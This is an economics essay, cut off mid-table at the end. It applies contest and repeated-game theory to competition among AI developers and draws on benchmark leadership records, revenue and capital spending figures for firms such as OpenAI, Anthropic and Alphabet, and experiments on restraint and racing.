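When a player must win ten battles in a row to take the prize, the winner of the first battle takes it only 56% of the time. The follower keeps fighting because a single win erases the leader's streak, which also gives the leader so much to lose that it keeps fighting too. As the required streak gets longer, the players' total effort approaches the full value of the prize.

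Deng and colleagues prove a general condition under which the players' spending uses up nearly the whole prize. The condition, which they call transient dominance, is that at some point before the end, each player will almost certainly be in a position worth almost nothing to it. In other words, whoever is ahead will almost certainly fall behind at some point. Until the contest ends, a player only spends and receives nothing, so its prospects at the start can't be better than its prospects in that weak position, apart from the small chance that it never gets there. Since neither player can expect to keep much, their spending must use up nearly the whole prize. Conversely, any contest that uses up nearly the whole prize must have this property.

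In one version of a tug of war, the contest has a fixed probability of returning to the start after each battle, which erases any lead. Suppose that probability is 20% and a player needs a lead of ten to win. Even if the player won ten battles in a row, the chance of no reset along the way would be only about 13%. Most leads disappear before a player can win the prize, so the follower has a reason to wait for the next reset. Deng and colleagues prove that total effort approaches the full value of the prize as the required lead grows, for any nonzero probability of a reset.

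Their other example is closer to a technology industry. A coin toss makes one firm the incumbent. In each round, there is some chance that the technology or customers' tastes shift, and the two firms must then fight to be the incumbent. Otherwise, the incumbent keeps its place without a fight. The fight favours the incumbent. For example, it might need to win only one battle, while the challenger has to win two before the incumbent wins any. Whoever is the incumbent after the last round gets the prize.

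Suppose a shift happens in half of the rounds. The challenger wins a fight with probability 12.5%, so the lead changes hands about once in 16 rounds. With enough rounds, the firms together still spend about 91% of the prize, even though an observer would probably call the incumbent dominant. If the challenger needs three wins instead of two, the lead changes hands even less often and total spending rises above 99%, though reaching that level takes many more rounds.

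In this model, the last five rounds of a 30-round contest account for about 61% of expected spending. Winning an early round is worth little, because someone else will probably be the incumbent by the time the prize arrives. By contrast, in Klumpp and Polborn's model of presidential primaries, where early wins keep counting, more than half of the spending goes into the first district. So firms competing for one big prize at a known date should spend early if leads last, and late if they don't.

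### One final prize or a market at every release

The proof by Deng and colleagues depends on contestants earning no revenue along the way, but AI developers earn revenue in every round.

Suppose the incumbency contest has no last round, and in each round the incumbent sells 70 and the challenger sells 30 of a market worth 100. Each round as incumbent is then worth an extra 40. The firms don't compete over the other 60, because each sells at least 30 whether it wins or loses. If they don't discount later profits, their combined spending averages about 36 per round, or 91% of the 40. With a discount factor of 0.9, spending falls to about 25 per round, because some of the benefit of winning comes later.

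When firms share a market, competition can use up most of the difference between the leader's revenue and the follower's, but not the whole market's revenue. If the incumbent sold 52 and the challenger 48, the leader would sell only 4 more than the follower, so firms would have little to gain from taking the lead, however often it changed hands.

Without a last round, the timing of spending also changes. Every contest is worth the same as the one before, and spending stays level over a long period instead of building up towards the end, though it is higher in rounds when the technology shifts. Only the firms' belief in a final prize could bring back the late surge. A developer that expects one firm to win a permanent advantage around a certain date, for example by automating AI research, would have reason to save its largest effort for the rounds just before that date, unless it also thought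 that leads won today would last until then.

How earlier wins affect later rounds of AI competition depends on what carries over between model generations. A ten-year compute contract still counts whatever happens in the next release, like a win in a tug of war. The top place in a capability ranking lasts until a rival does better, like a winning streak. If the methods that worked for one generation suddenly stopped working for the next, that would be a reset.

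### What happened in other industries

Evidence on these theories from industries with successive product generations is mixed. According to Athey and Schmutzler, leaders commonly extend their leads where each customer makes the product more valuable to the others, as with videocassette recorders and computer operating systems, or where a firm's costs fall as it produces more. But even in such industries, followers have sometimes invested heavily and taken the lead. Athey and Schmutzler cite earlier studies of semiconductors, mainframe computers and aircraft.

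Steinmetz reads the field evidence as favouring action-reaction. He cites studies by Khanna, Lerner, and Czarnitzki and Kraft in which the firm that is behind tries to catch up, and being a challenger increases the incentive to innovate while defending a position reduces it. But a follower that improves quickly may not be working harder, since it can often copy what the leader had to discover.

Doraszelski and colleagues studied investment more directly, using 29,441 yearly records from 4,998 companies. Companies tended to invest more the year after their closest competitors did. The estimated response was small, at 0.027 for the closest competitor and 0.077 for the average of the closest five, and it disappeared when they replaced these competitors with random firms from the same industry. This suggests that firms tend to respond to a rival's spending by investing more rather than giving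 up. But the data cover ordinary investment in all kinds of business, and the study didn't sort firms into leaders and followers.

The computer processor industry is more like AI, with a few firms and frequent new generations. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) estimated a model of Intel's and AMD's prices and research spending, in which buyers decide when to replace their computers. When they simulated the industry without AMD, product quality improved 4.2% faster, but buyers were $12 billion a year worse off because Intel charged more.

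This seems to contradict the idea that a close race brings out the most effort. Part of the explanation is that processors last for years. A monopolist still has to compete with the chips it sold earlier, because customers won't upgrade unless the new ones are clearly better. Without a rival, it can also charge more for the improvement. AI customers mostly pay for use and own nothing afterwards, so an AI developer without rivals would have less need to outdo its own last model, and the 4.2% probably doesn't carry over.

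Ofek and Sarvary (2003), in *R&D, Marketing, and the Success of Next-Generation Products*, separate two advantages that a leader can take into the next generation. A leader that is better at research tends to invest more in it than its rivals and stay ahead, while a leader whose advantage is its reputation tends to invest less than its rivals. For AI, that would make a lead in research tools more durable than a lead in brand recognition, even if both bring in the same revenue today.

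A large lead in video-game consoles can disappear within one generation. By the manufacturers' counts, Sony sold more than 150 million PlayStation 2 consoles, against about 24 million for Microsoft's Xbox and 22 million for Nintendo's GameCube. That gave Sony more than three quarters of the three companies' sales. In the next generation, Nintendo sold about 102 million Wii consoles, Sony sold about 87 million PlayStation 3s, and Microsoft sold at least 84 million Xbox 360s. Sony's share fell to about a third. Nintendo led that generation but sold fewer than 14 million of the Wii's successor, the Wii U.

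A new console generation is somewhat like a reset, because customers have to buy a new machine anyway. A company that guesses wrong about price or design is stuck with that choice for years. Nintendo also won with the Wii by choosing motion controls and cheaper, less powerful hardware, much as the follower in Cabral's model avoids the leader's line of research. In that model, the follower's approach is less likely to succeed than the leader's, and one success is little evidence of how often such attempts fail.

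AI generations are much shorter than console generations, which usually last five years or more. An AI developer can replace a bad release within months, and its customers can switch without buying new equipment. Both should make leads easier to reverse. But a console maker's factories and chips for one generation are of limited use in the next, whereas an AI developer can train its next model in the same data centres. Sony's loss of the lead is therefore better evidence of how fast customers can move than of how long an advantage in compute can last.

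## Have AI leads lasted, and has spending come in bursts?

The top place in AI has usually changed hands within weeks. Epoch AI tracks it with its Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score for each model. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks.

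### Models and firms

Leads look longer if we measure them by firm instead of by model, because a firm often beats its own record. The table lists the main record-setting models from April 2025 to June 2026, with Epoch's scores and the number of days until another model matched or passed each one.

| Released | Model | Firm | Score | Days on top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 84 |
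| 9 July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.1 | 29 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.5 | 42 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.4 | 23 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.7 | 56 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 155.9 | 28 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.9 | 49 |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.3 | 47 |
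| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 161.0 | |

The record passed to a new model six times between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, but four of those times OpenAI was replacing its own model. OpenAI held the record for 283 of the 306 days from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, in two spells of 103 and 180 days, while a typical model held it for seven weeks.

The margins were often too small to mean much. GPT-5.2 Pro beat Gemini 3 Pro by 1.3 points, although Epoch's uncertainty range for Gemini 3 Pro alone is almost ten points wide. When Claude Fable 5 came out, Epoch gave it 161 points and GPT-5.5 Pro 160, which ProPakistani reported as Anthropic's first lead since 2024. Epoch's later estimates put GPT-5.5 Pro ahead by 0.3 points, so Anthropic led in June only according to the earlier edition of the index.

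OpenAI's largest lead in this period came in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 Pro scored five points more than the best model from any other firm, Claude Opus 4.7. At the pace the record score has risen since GPT-5, a five-point gain takes a little under four months. Anthropic closed the gap in 47 days. Open models take longer to catch up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, reached a score that closed models had first passed five months earlier. For Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June, the lag was seven months.

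### Revenue

OpenAI led in revenue for much longer than any model led the index. It began selling ChatGPT subscriptions in February 2023, and its 2025 revenue was $13.07 billion, according to an audited statement that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. *Anthropic, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) treats that figure as reported rather than filed. Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to its IPO filing, as reported in *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (Financial Express, 2026). OpenAI therefore had 74% of the two firms' combined revenue in 2025.

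OpenAI lost that lead in about one quarter. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $4.7 billion, while OpenAI was earning up to $2 billion a month. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion. The table shows what happened next and gives the source of each figure.

| Measure, 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, April to June | $11.6bn (filing) | about $6.7bn (worked out from unnamed sources) |
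| Revenue, July to September | $17.0bn (filing) | about $10bn (unnamed source) |
| Annualized revenue, end of September | $71bn (company) | close to $50bn (finance chief, in an interview) |
| Annualized revenue, end of October | $81bn (company) | |
| Annualized revenue, end of November | | $50bn (unnamed sources) |

Anthropic's quarterly figures come from Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and its annualized figures come from NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue comes from a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized figures come from a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). Its second-quarter revenue is calculated from PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue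 Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), which gives an operating loss of $10.1 billion, or 150% of revenue.

Figures from the unnamed sources may be unreliable. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, puts OpenAI's annualized revenue at $50 billion, down from an earlier figure of about $70 billion, and attributes the change partly to accounting treatment. The article is from a small news site, but OpenAI's finance chief has since given nearly the same lower figure on the record.

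The two firms also count revenue differently. Anthropic books the fees it pays to cloud partners as a marketing cost instead of subtracting them from revenue. In the first half of 2026, partner fees and marketing together equaled about 19% of its revenue. Even with that whole share subtracted, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would be about $13.7 billion, compared with OpenAI's $10 billion.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues both grew by nearly half between the second and third quarters, so Anthropic's share of their combined revenue stayed at about 63%. Press reports in the autumn described OpenAI as recovering and Anthropic as slowing, which suggested a bigger change than the quarterly figures show.

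Anthropic overtook OpenAI on revenue while OpenAI's models led Epoch's index, a broad average of test scores. PYMNTS, citing the Wall Street Journal, credits Claude's coding tool for much of Anthropic's growth. Businesses seem to buy the model that does their own work best, which may not be the one with the highest average score. Epoch's index is therefore a poor measure of who wins each round of competition in the market, and I would give revenue more weight where the two disagree.

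OpenAI has kept its lead among consumers. About 85% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, by InterCapital's estimate, while Blake reports that business customers passed half of OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter. Those shares imply that Anthropic earned roughly $14 billion from businesses that quarter and OpenAI $5 billion, but that OpenAI earned about twice as much as Anthropic from everyone else. OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, which implies a total of nearly 1.2 billion weekly users. Google is close behind, with a billion Gemini users by Alphabet's count, according to ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, though that count may not be weekly.

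Single releases still move revenue. OpenAI's sales jumped after it launched GPT-6 in September 2026, but at the end of November its annualized revenue was no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal outlook. The Wall Street Journal's sources blame a lukewarm response to GPT-6.2. But that model had been out for less than two weeks, and Gupta reports in *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* that a billing error undercharged most users for it at first.

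PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) claims that benchmark leads have a half-life of six to 12 months and that switching costs last longer. That half-life is too long, given how briefly leaders have held first place. The claim about switching costs fits OpenAI's three-year revenue lead better than it fits the loss of that lead. Anthropic may not have needed to win over many of OpenAI's customers to take the lead, though, because the market grew so fast that most of the money in it was new.

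### Capital spending

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta build most of the data centres that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compares their spending plans for 2026 as they stood at three points in the year.

| Firm | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |
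| Microsoft | $140bn or more (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |

Microsoft's cut in October was due to late deliveries, not a decision to invest less. By Fitzgerald's count, the four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. His growth rates imply about $133 billion in the first quarter and $172 billion in the second. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, gives a slightly lower third-quarter total of $207 billion and a plan of $232 billion for the fourth. Spending thus grew very fast but without a spike, rising by 29%, then 22%, with a further rise of about 11% planned.

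We can check whether spending outran the market by comparing it with the revenue of the three big cloud businesses, which rent out much of this capacity. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's took in $46 billion, Microsoft's Azure $33.2 billion and Google's $30.7 billion, for a total of about $110 billion. Their growth rates imply about $71 billion a year earlier. Capital spending was 1.6 times cloud revenue in 2025 (113/71) and 1.9 times in 2026 (207/110). Both ratios are rough, since Meta has no comparable cloud business and much cloud revenue has nothing to do with AI. Still, the ratio rose, as we would expect if firms were building early for a bigger market or a lasting advantage.

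Big Tech firms increasingly fund their AI spending with outside money. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together had $36.4 billion left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 but were $45.2 billion short a year later. Alphabet's shares fell by a record amount after its results. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that all four firms nevertheless kept to their spending plans.

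OpenAI has revised its plans more than once. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that it had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. In February 2026, CNBC reported that the company was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. By December, the Wall Street Journal put its commitments at about $750 billion by the end of the decade. The three figures cover different periods and mix contracts with targets, so they don't show that OpenAI lowered its effort and then raised it again. Headline totals like these are also of little use for estimating spending in any one round.

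### An approximate effort rate

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is a crude estimate of the market, V. It leaves out Google, xAI and the Chinese developers, so the effort rate comes out too high. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure bill can stand in for its effort.

That bill was $7.3 billion in 2025, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. About $5 billion of it came in the second half. For the first nine months of 2026, it rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, to about $18.8 billion. Subtracting the first half's $8.95 billion leaves $9.8 billion for the third quarter. For OpenAI, the table uses The Information's figure of about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, and about $6 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

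| Period | Anthropic revenue | OpenAI revenue | V | Anthropic compute | Compute ÷ own revenue | Compute ÷ V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $1.2bn | $4.3bn | $5.5bn | $2.3bn | 2.0 | 0.43 |
| Second half of 2025 | $3.4bn | $8.8bn | $12.2bn | $5.0bn | 1.5 | 0.41 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3bn | $12.7bn | $29.0bn | $8.9bn | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0bn | $10.0bn | $27.0bn | $9.8bn | 0.58 | 0.36 |

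Anthropic's spending fell steeply relative to its own revenue, mostly because its share of the market grew. Relative to the market, its spending fell by about a quarter and then recovered some of that.

Part of the compute bill pays for serving customers, which isn't effort in the model's sense. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent at least $1.20 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2025 and $5.93 billion a year later. Divided by V, that is 0.22 and 0.20. This spending grew about fivefold in a year, and the market Anthropic was competing for grew about as fast. These ratios are the closest thing in the record to the constant rate that the models predict for firms that stay roughly level.

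The third quarter of 2026 looks more like a burst. Anthropic's compute bill rose by about 75% in three months, while its revenue rose by less than 50%. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to compute bought at short notice, which would be about half the quarter's bill if all of it fell in that quarter. Anthropic's models were relatively weak that summer, so the firm may have been spending to catch up. But Asianet Newsable reports that its cloud partners weren't willing to supply all the capacity it wanted, and it may simply have paid more per chip to keep up with demand.

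NDTV Profit reports that its contracts include $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months after September 2026. That is about 1.8 times the third-quarter pace. If the market grows by the same factor, the effort rate will stay near 0.36.

OpenAI doesn't publish its compute bill, but its total costs can be calculated from its revenue and operating loss. They were $34 billion in 2025 (nearly half of it paid to Microsoft), about $16.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and $20.9 billion in the third. Dividing these costs by V gives 1.9, 0.92 and 0.78. The same calculation for Anthropic gives 0.72, 0.58 and 0.65. OpenAI's ratio has fallen by more than half, while Anthropic's has changed little.

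These totals also allow a rough test of the share formula. OpenAI accounted for 73% of the two firms' costs in 2025 and 74% of their revenue, close to the proportional split that a simple share contest predicts. In the third quarter of 2026 it accounted for 54% of the costs but only 37% of the revenue. The formula fits those figures only if a dollar spent by Anthropic was about as effective as two spent by OpenAI. The 2025 match may be partly luck, because costs rise with revenue anyway. Even so, OpenAI's large share in 2025 didn't make its later spending more effective than Anthropic's, which counts against a high k.

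Little is known about training compute, the part of firms' effort most directly tied to their models. Epoch estimates that training took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations for GPT-5 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, but labels both estimates speculative. If they are right, Grok 4 used more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5 but scored three points lower. Epoch gives no estimates for the record-setting models after GPT-5, so outsiders can't tell whether firms concentrated their training budgets on particular models.

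### Google after ChatGPT

ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported in December that Google's managers had declared a "code red" and were moving teams onto AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis.

Alphabet's capital spending barely rose in the first year after it lost the round, from $31.5 billion in 2022 to $32.3 billion in 2023, then jumped to $52.5 billion in 2024, according to its annual results. In that first year, the company reorganized its staff and priorities and announced 12,000 job cuts. The 2024 jump might be a delayed response, given the lead times for chips and data centres, but its rivals were also spending more by then. Google took the top of Epoch's index with Gemini 3 Pro almost three years after ChatGPT's release, which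 is longer than less patient owners might have allowed.

### Meta after Llama 4

Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025 to a poor reception. Two months later it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Mark Zuckerberg then put Wang in charge of a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and used very large pay offers to recruit researchers from rival laboratories. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from the same division.

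Most of the increase in Meta's capital spending in 2025 was planned before Llama 4 was released. Meta spent $39.2 billion in 2024, and in January 2025 Zuckerberg announced a budget of $60 to $65 billion for the year. The final figure was $72.2 billion, so Llama 4's failure can account for at most the last $10 billion or so. Meta's planned spending roughly doubled again in 2026, but so did Alphabet's, which had risen to $91.4 billion in 2025, even though Alphabet had just won a round with Gemini 3. Meta's clearest response to losing was therefore its hiring, which rivals didn't match.

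Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. Epoch scores it at 154.6, level with the record-holder of four months earlier and 3.3 points behind the leader when it was released. Meta had released Llama's weights but kept Muse Spark's private, giving up the strategy it had used to compete in the previous round. By the autumn Meta was spending more than it earned for the first time since its stock market listing in 2012, and it told investors that it would invest even more in AI.

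### OpenAI after Gemini 3

Altman sent OpenAI's staff a "code red" memo on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Gemini 3 Pro took the lead, according to The Wall Street Journal and The Information. He told them to focus on improving ChatGPT and put off work on advertising, shopping and health agents, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

GPT-5.2 followed ten days later, and its Pro version took back the top of the index. OpenAI could not have built a new model in that time, however much it spent, so the work must already have been well under way. The memo could, however, change which projects got staff and computing power. Any effect on the longer-term budget seems to have been a reduction, since CNBC reported a lower compute target two months later.

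OpenAI's retreat from other projects was brief. It started selling advertising in ChatGPT in early 2026, and its finance chief said sales reached a $3 billion annual rate on Cyber Monday that year, though she warned against reading much into one day. OpenAI had more trouble keeping business customers, whom it was losing to Anthropic even while its models led the index. To compete for them, it cut prices sharply and put more work into AI agents. In the third quarter of 2026, its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, but revenue grew faster.

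### Steady effort or decisive rounds

None of the three firms gave up, and none of the leaders eased off. This is evidence against the strong discouragement effect that appears when one win makes the next much easier. The record fits better with frequent catch-up and steady effort, in which leads are short, followers keep spending and research compute grows in line with the market. The main evidence that spending comes in bursts is the rise in capital spending relative to cloud revenue, but that rise fits a build-up of capacity ahead of demand just as well as a fight over a lasting lead.

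The three cases are also a biased sample. Google and Meta could pay for a comeback out of advertising, and OpenAI could raise money from investors. Smaller developers did drop out. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, Amazon hired the founders of Adept, and Google hired the founders of Character.AI. All three start-ups had been building their own large models. If we studied only the firms that could afford to continue, we would find no discouragement even if it were common.

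Investor funding may also be masking the effect among the larger firms. OpenAI ended September 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to cover operating losses at the third-quarter rate for about three years, or six half-yearly rounds. A loss of funding would test this, and the early signs are mixed. OpenAI cut its latest fundraising target from about $30 billion to about $20 billion, while Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing.

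Because the market is growing so fast, any conclusion about the timing of spending is provisional. If firms spend with next year's market in mind, Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2025 was 8% of its target, the $29 billion market of the first half of 2026. Its $8.95 billion bill for the first half of 2026 would be 17% of the market a year later if market revenue stays at its third-quarter pace into 2027, but only 6% if the market grows fivefold again. That spending would count as a burst in the first case and as easing off in the second.

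## Can rivals who meet at every release hold back?

Two firms sharing a market of 100 would each keep 50 instead of 25 if neither spent anything, but in a single round either could break the deal and take the whole market by spending a token sum. Firms that meet at every release can each hold back for as long as the other does, knowing that breaking the deal would mean a fight in every later round.

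### How patient the firms must be

Suppose both firms spend almost nothing until one of them breaks the deal, and after that both spend 25 in every round for good. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. A firm that keeps the deal earns 50 a round. A firm that breaks it earns about 100 once and 25 a round afterwards. It gains 50 now and loses 25 in each later round. With a discount factor of b, the later losses are worth 25·b/(1−b) today, so keeping the deal pays if

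25 · b/(1−b) ≥ 50

which means that b must be at least 2/3. Deck and colleagues derive the same threshold in an appendix to their study of incumbents.

If rounds last six months, a firm with b = 2/3 wants a return of 125% a year. Most investors settle for less, so impatience alone shouldn't stop two AI developers from holding back. But b also depends on the risk that a firm won't be around for the next round. If b would otherwise be 0.9, a 30% chance that the firm runs out of money or sells itself before the next release lowers it to 0.63, which is below 2/3, and the deal fails. The deal also fails if both firms know which round is the last. Neither can punish the other after that round, so both fight in it. Since they will fight then anyway, they have nothing to lose by fighting in the round before, and so on back to the first.

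Slow responses also make restraint harder. If the rival needs L rounds to respond, the cheat takes the whole market for L rounds, and the condition becomes b^L ≥ 2/3. With a two-round delay, b must be at least 0.82, and with a three-round delay, at least 0.87. A developer that orders chips 12 to 18 months ahead may well need two or three rounds to respond to a rival's surprise move.

Firms need less patience to keep a less ambitious deal. If each firm agrees to spend a little, a cheat can no longer take the whole market for a token sum. The table uses Deck and colleagues' formulas with V = 100.

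| Agreed spending per firm | Profit per round if both keep to it | Best profit from breaking it, first round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 49 | 81 | 0.57 |
| 5 | 45 | 60.3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 40 | 46.8 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 30 | 30.6 | 0.10 |

Even very impatient firms could cut their spending from 25 to 10. AI developers may have little choice but to aim for a partial deal, since they pay for much of their computing capacity whether they use it or not.

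A deal to hold back is harder to keep when there are more rivals. Brookins and Jindapon (2024), in *Collusion in Large Contests*, work out the minimum discount factor needed to sustain a deal among any number of contestants. If n firms spend nothing while the deal lasts, the minimum is n/(n+1), or 0.75 for three firms and 0.83 for five. It rises with n because each firm's share of the market under the deal shrinks, while a firm that cheats still takes the whole market.

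Restraint is also easiest to sustain just before a lasting jump in demand. If the market is worth 300 this round and 100 in every later round, a firm that breaks the deal gains 150 now and loses 25 in each later round, so the deal holds only if b is at least 0.86. If the market is worth 100 now and 300 in every later round, the firm gains 50 and loses 75 in each later round, so b needs to be only 0.4. When success carries over between rounds, however, firms compete hardest in the round just before the jump.

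### When breaking the deal brings a lasting lead

So far, the firm that breaks the deal goes back to equal terms with its rival afterwards. Suppose instead that the round it wins gives it customers, data and revenue that leave it with a share s of every later market. As in the contests where success carries over, a firm with share s makes a profit of V·s² in a round when both firms fight. The deal then holds if a steady 50 is worth at least as much as 100 now followed by 100·s² a round:

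50/(1−b) ≥ 100 + 100·s²·b/(1−b)

Rearranging gives b ≥ 0.5/(1−s²).

| Cheat's share of later rounds (s) | Cheat's later profit per round | Rival's later profit per round | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 36 | 16 | 0.78 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 9 | 0.98 |
| above 0.71 | more than 50 | less than 9 | impossible |

At a share of about 0.71, the firm that cheats makes as much profit while fighting as it made under the deal. The threat of a fight then no longer deters it, however patient it is. Its rival's profit falls from 50 a round to less than 9, so each firm has a reason to break the deal before the other does.

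Restraint becomes possible again when the firm left behind can catch up. If the firm that cheats holds 70% of the market for one round and the firms are level from then on, the threshold falls from 0.98 to about 0.73. When rivals can copy each other's models within a round or two, a surprise move gains a firm less and does less harm to its rivals.

A decisive round in the future can also prevent restraint today. Suppose both firms expect that in two years one release will settle the market for good, perhaps because it automates AI research. No deal can hold in that round, and its result will decide what happens afterwards, whatever the firms did before. They therefore have nothing to lose by breaking the deal in the round before it, so the deal fails in every earlier round too, including the present one, as it does when they know which round is last. If they don't know when the decisive round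 will come, the deal can survive, but the chance that it comes next lowers the effective value of b.

### What people do in repeated contests

Experimenters can't change how patient people are, so they vary how likely a contest is to continue. If a pair has a 5/6 chance of playing again after every contest, future prizes lose value as they would with b = 5/6.

Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth (2021), in *Indefinitely repeated contests*, found that people spent less when they could expect a longer series, as the theory predicts, although the difference shrank as they gained experience. They also spent less than people in a series with a fixed end and the same expected length. These findings may be fragile, because the manuscript that this paper replaced, *Indefinitely Repeated Contests* (Brookins, Ryvkin and Smyth, 2018), found no support for the prediction about longer series. The 2021 paper used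 clearer instructions and a new sample that was 50% larger.

The theory predicts equal restraint whether one winner takes the prize or the contestants share it. In the 2021 experiment, people who shared the prize held back less, though only in the longer series. That is a bad sign for restraint among AI developers, which share their market. The result also contrasts with the experiment by Cason and colleagues, in which people faced new opponents every period and spent less when they shared the prize.

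According to Deck and colleagues, participants in the Brookins experiment spent close to the one-round prediction of V/4. People usually spend well above that in one-off contests, so repetition seems to have removed the excess without leading participants to agree to spend nothing.

Deck and colleagues found even less restraint. The chance of continuing in their experiment was 5/6, above the 2/3 threshold, so pairs could in theory have kept their spending at almost zero. But they overspent in both versions, and most when the winner could carry over part of its spending.

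Their data also contain little sign of the punishment that restraint depends on. Without carryover, people didn't react significantly to what their opponent had spent in the previous contest. With winner carryover, challengers backed off instead of retaliating, spending about 17 cents less for every extra dollar the incumbent had spent. Deck and colleagues describe incumbents as retaliating against aggressive challengers, but the estimated response was only 4 cents on the dollar and not significantly different from zero.

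### When an incumbent's advantage destroys cooperation

AI firms may also need to cooperate on a shared project, such as a safety standard, while competing for customers. *The Political Hare and the Stag Hunt* (Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studied a similar situation in politics, where parties compete in elections and then have to pass laws together. Students at Purdue University played in groups of three, and each round had a 7/8 chance of being followed by another. Each player first decided whether to cooperate on a joint project or play safe. A player who played safe earned 60. When the players had equal power, a player who cooperated earned 110 if the other two also cooperated, but only 50 if one of them played safe.

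The players then spent money to gain power, which determined how they divided the proceeds of the next project. Each dollar's effect was proportional to the power the player already had, which is the rule for carryover of success with k = 1.

Small differences in power grew larger under this rule. Under the experiment's payoffs, a player with two thirds of the power earned 181 when everyone cooperated, while a player with less than about a tenth did better by playing safe. Once that player left, the other two earned less than 60 from cooperating, so the project collapsed. In an earlier experiment by the same team, about 75% of players cooperated at first and about 15% later. *Evolution of cooperation in the indefinitely repeated…* also reports that cooperation broke down when people could freely choose how much to spend on the contest.

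Rosokha and colleagues then capped spending on power at 10 per round. Over all rounds, 73% of choices were cooperative with the cap and 37% without it. From the eighth round on, the figures were 60% and 15%. According to their theory, a cap of 50 shouldn't help, because stronger players could still use their advantage. In another version, the players voted on a cap, and most groups learned to agree on a low one.

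These results depend partly on people not looking far ahead. Rosokha and colleagues point out that fully forward-looking players could keep cooperating without any cap by threatening never to cooperate again after a breach. Their prediction of collapse assumes that players respond only to the last round. A company with lawyers and planners might do better than a group of students, but it would also see more clearly how a small early lead could grow.

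### When racing endangers both firms

So far the only reason to hold back has been to save money. AI developers might also hold back if racing could cause a disaster that ruins all of them. That is the only reason for restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, there is no danger while the better of the two firms' AI models is below a safety threshold. The threshold represents progress in alignment research and institutions, and it rises at a fixed rate below the firms' top speed. Once the better AI model passes the threshold, a disaster can end both firms' profits at any moment, and pausing doesn't remove the danger until the threshold catches up.

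Suppose that safety advances at half of top speed and, as in one of the paper's examples, each unit of a firm's own capability raises its profit at a rate of 2, while each unit of its rival's lowers it at a rate of 1. If both firms race instead of keeping to the safe pace, their profits grow faster by (1 − 0.5) × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per unit of time. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − 0.5) × 2 = 1. The firms' choices depend on how these numbers compare with the rate of disaster when they race.

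| Rate of disaster per unit of time | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both race |
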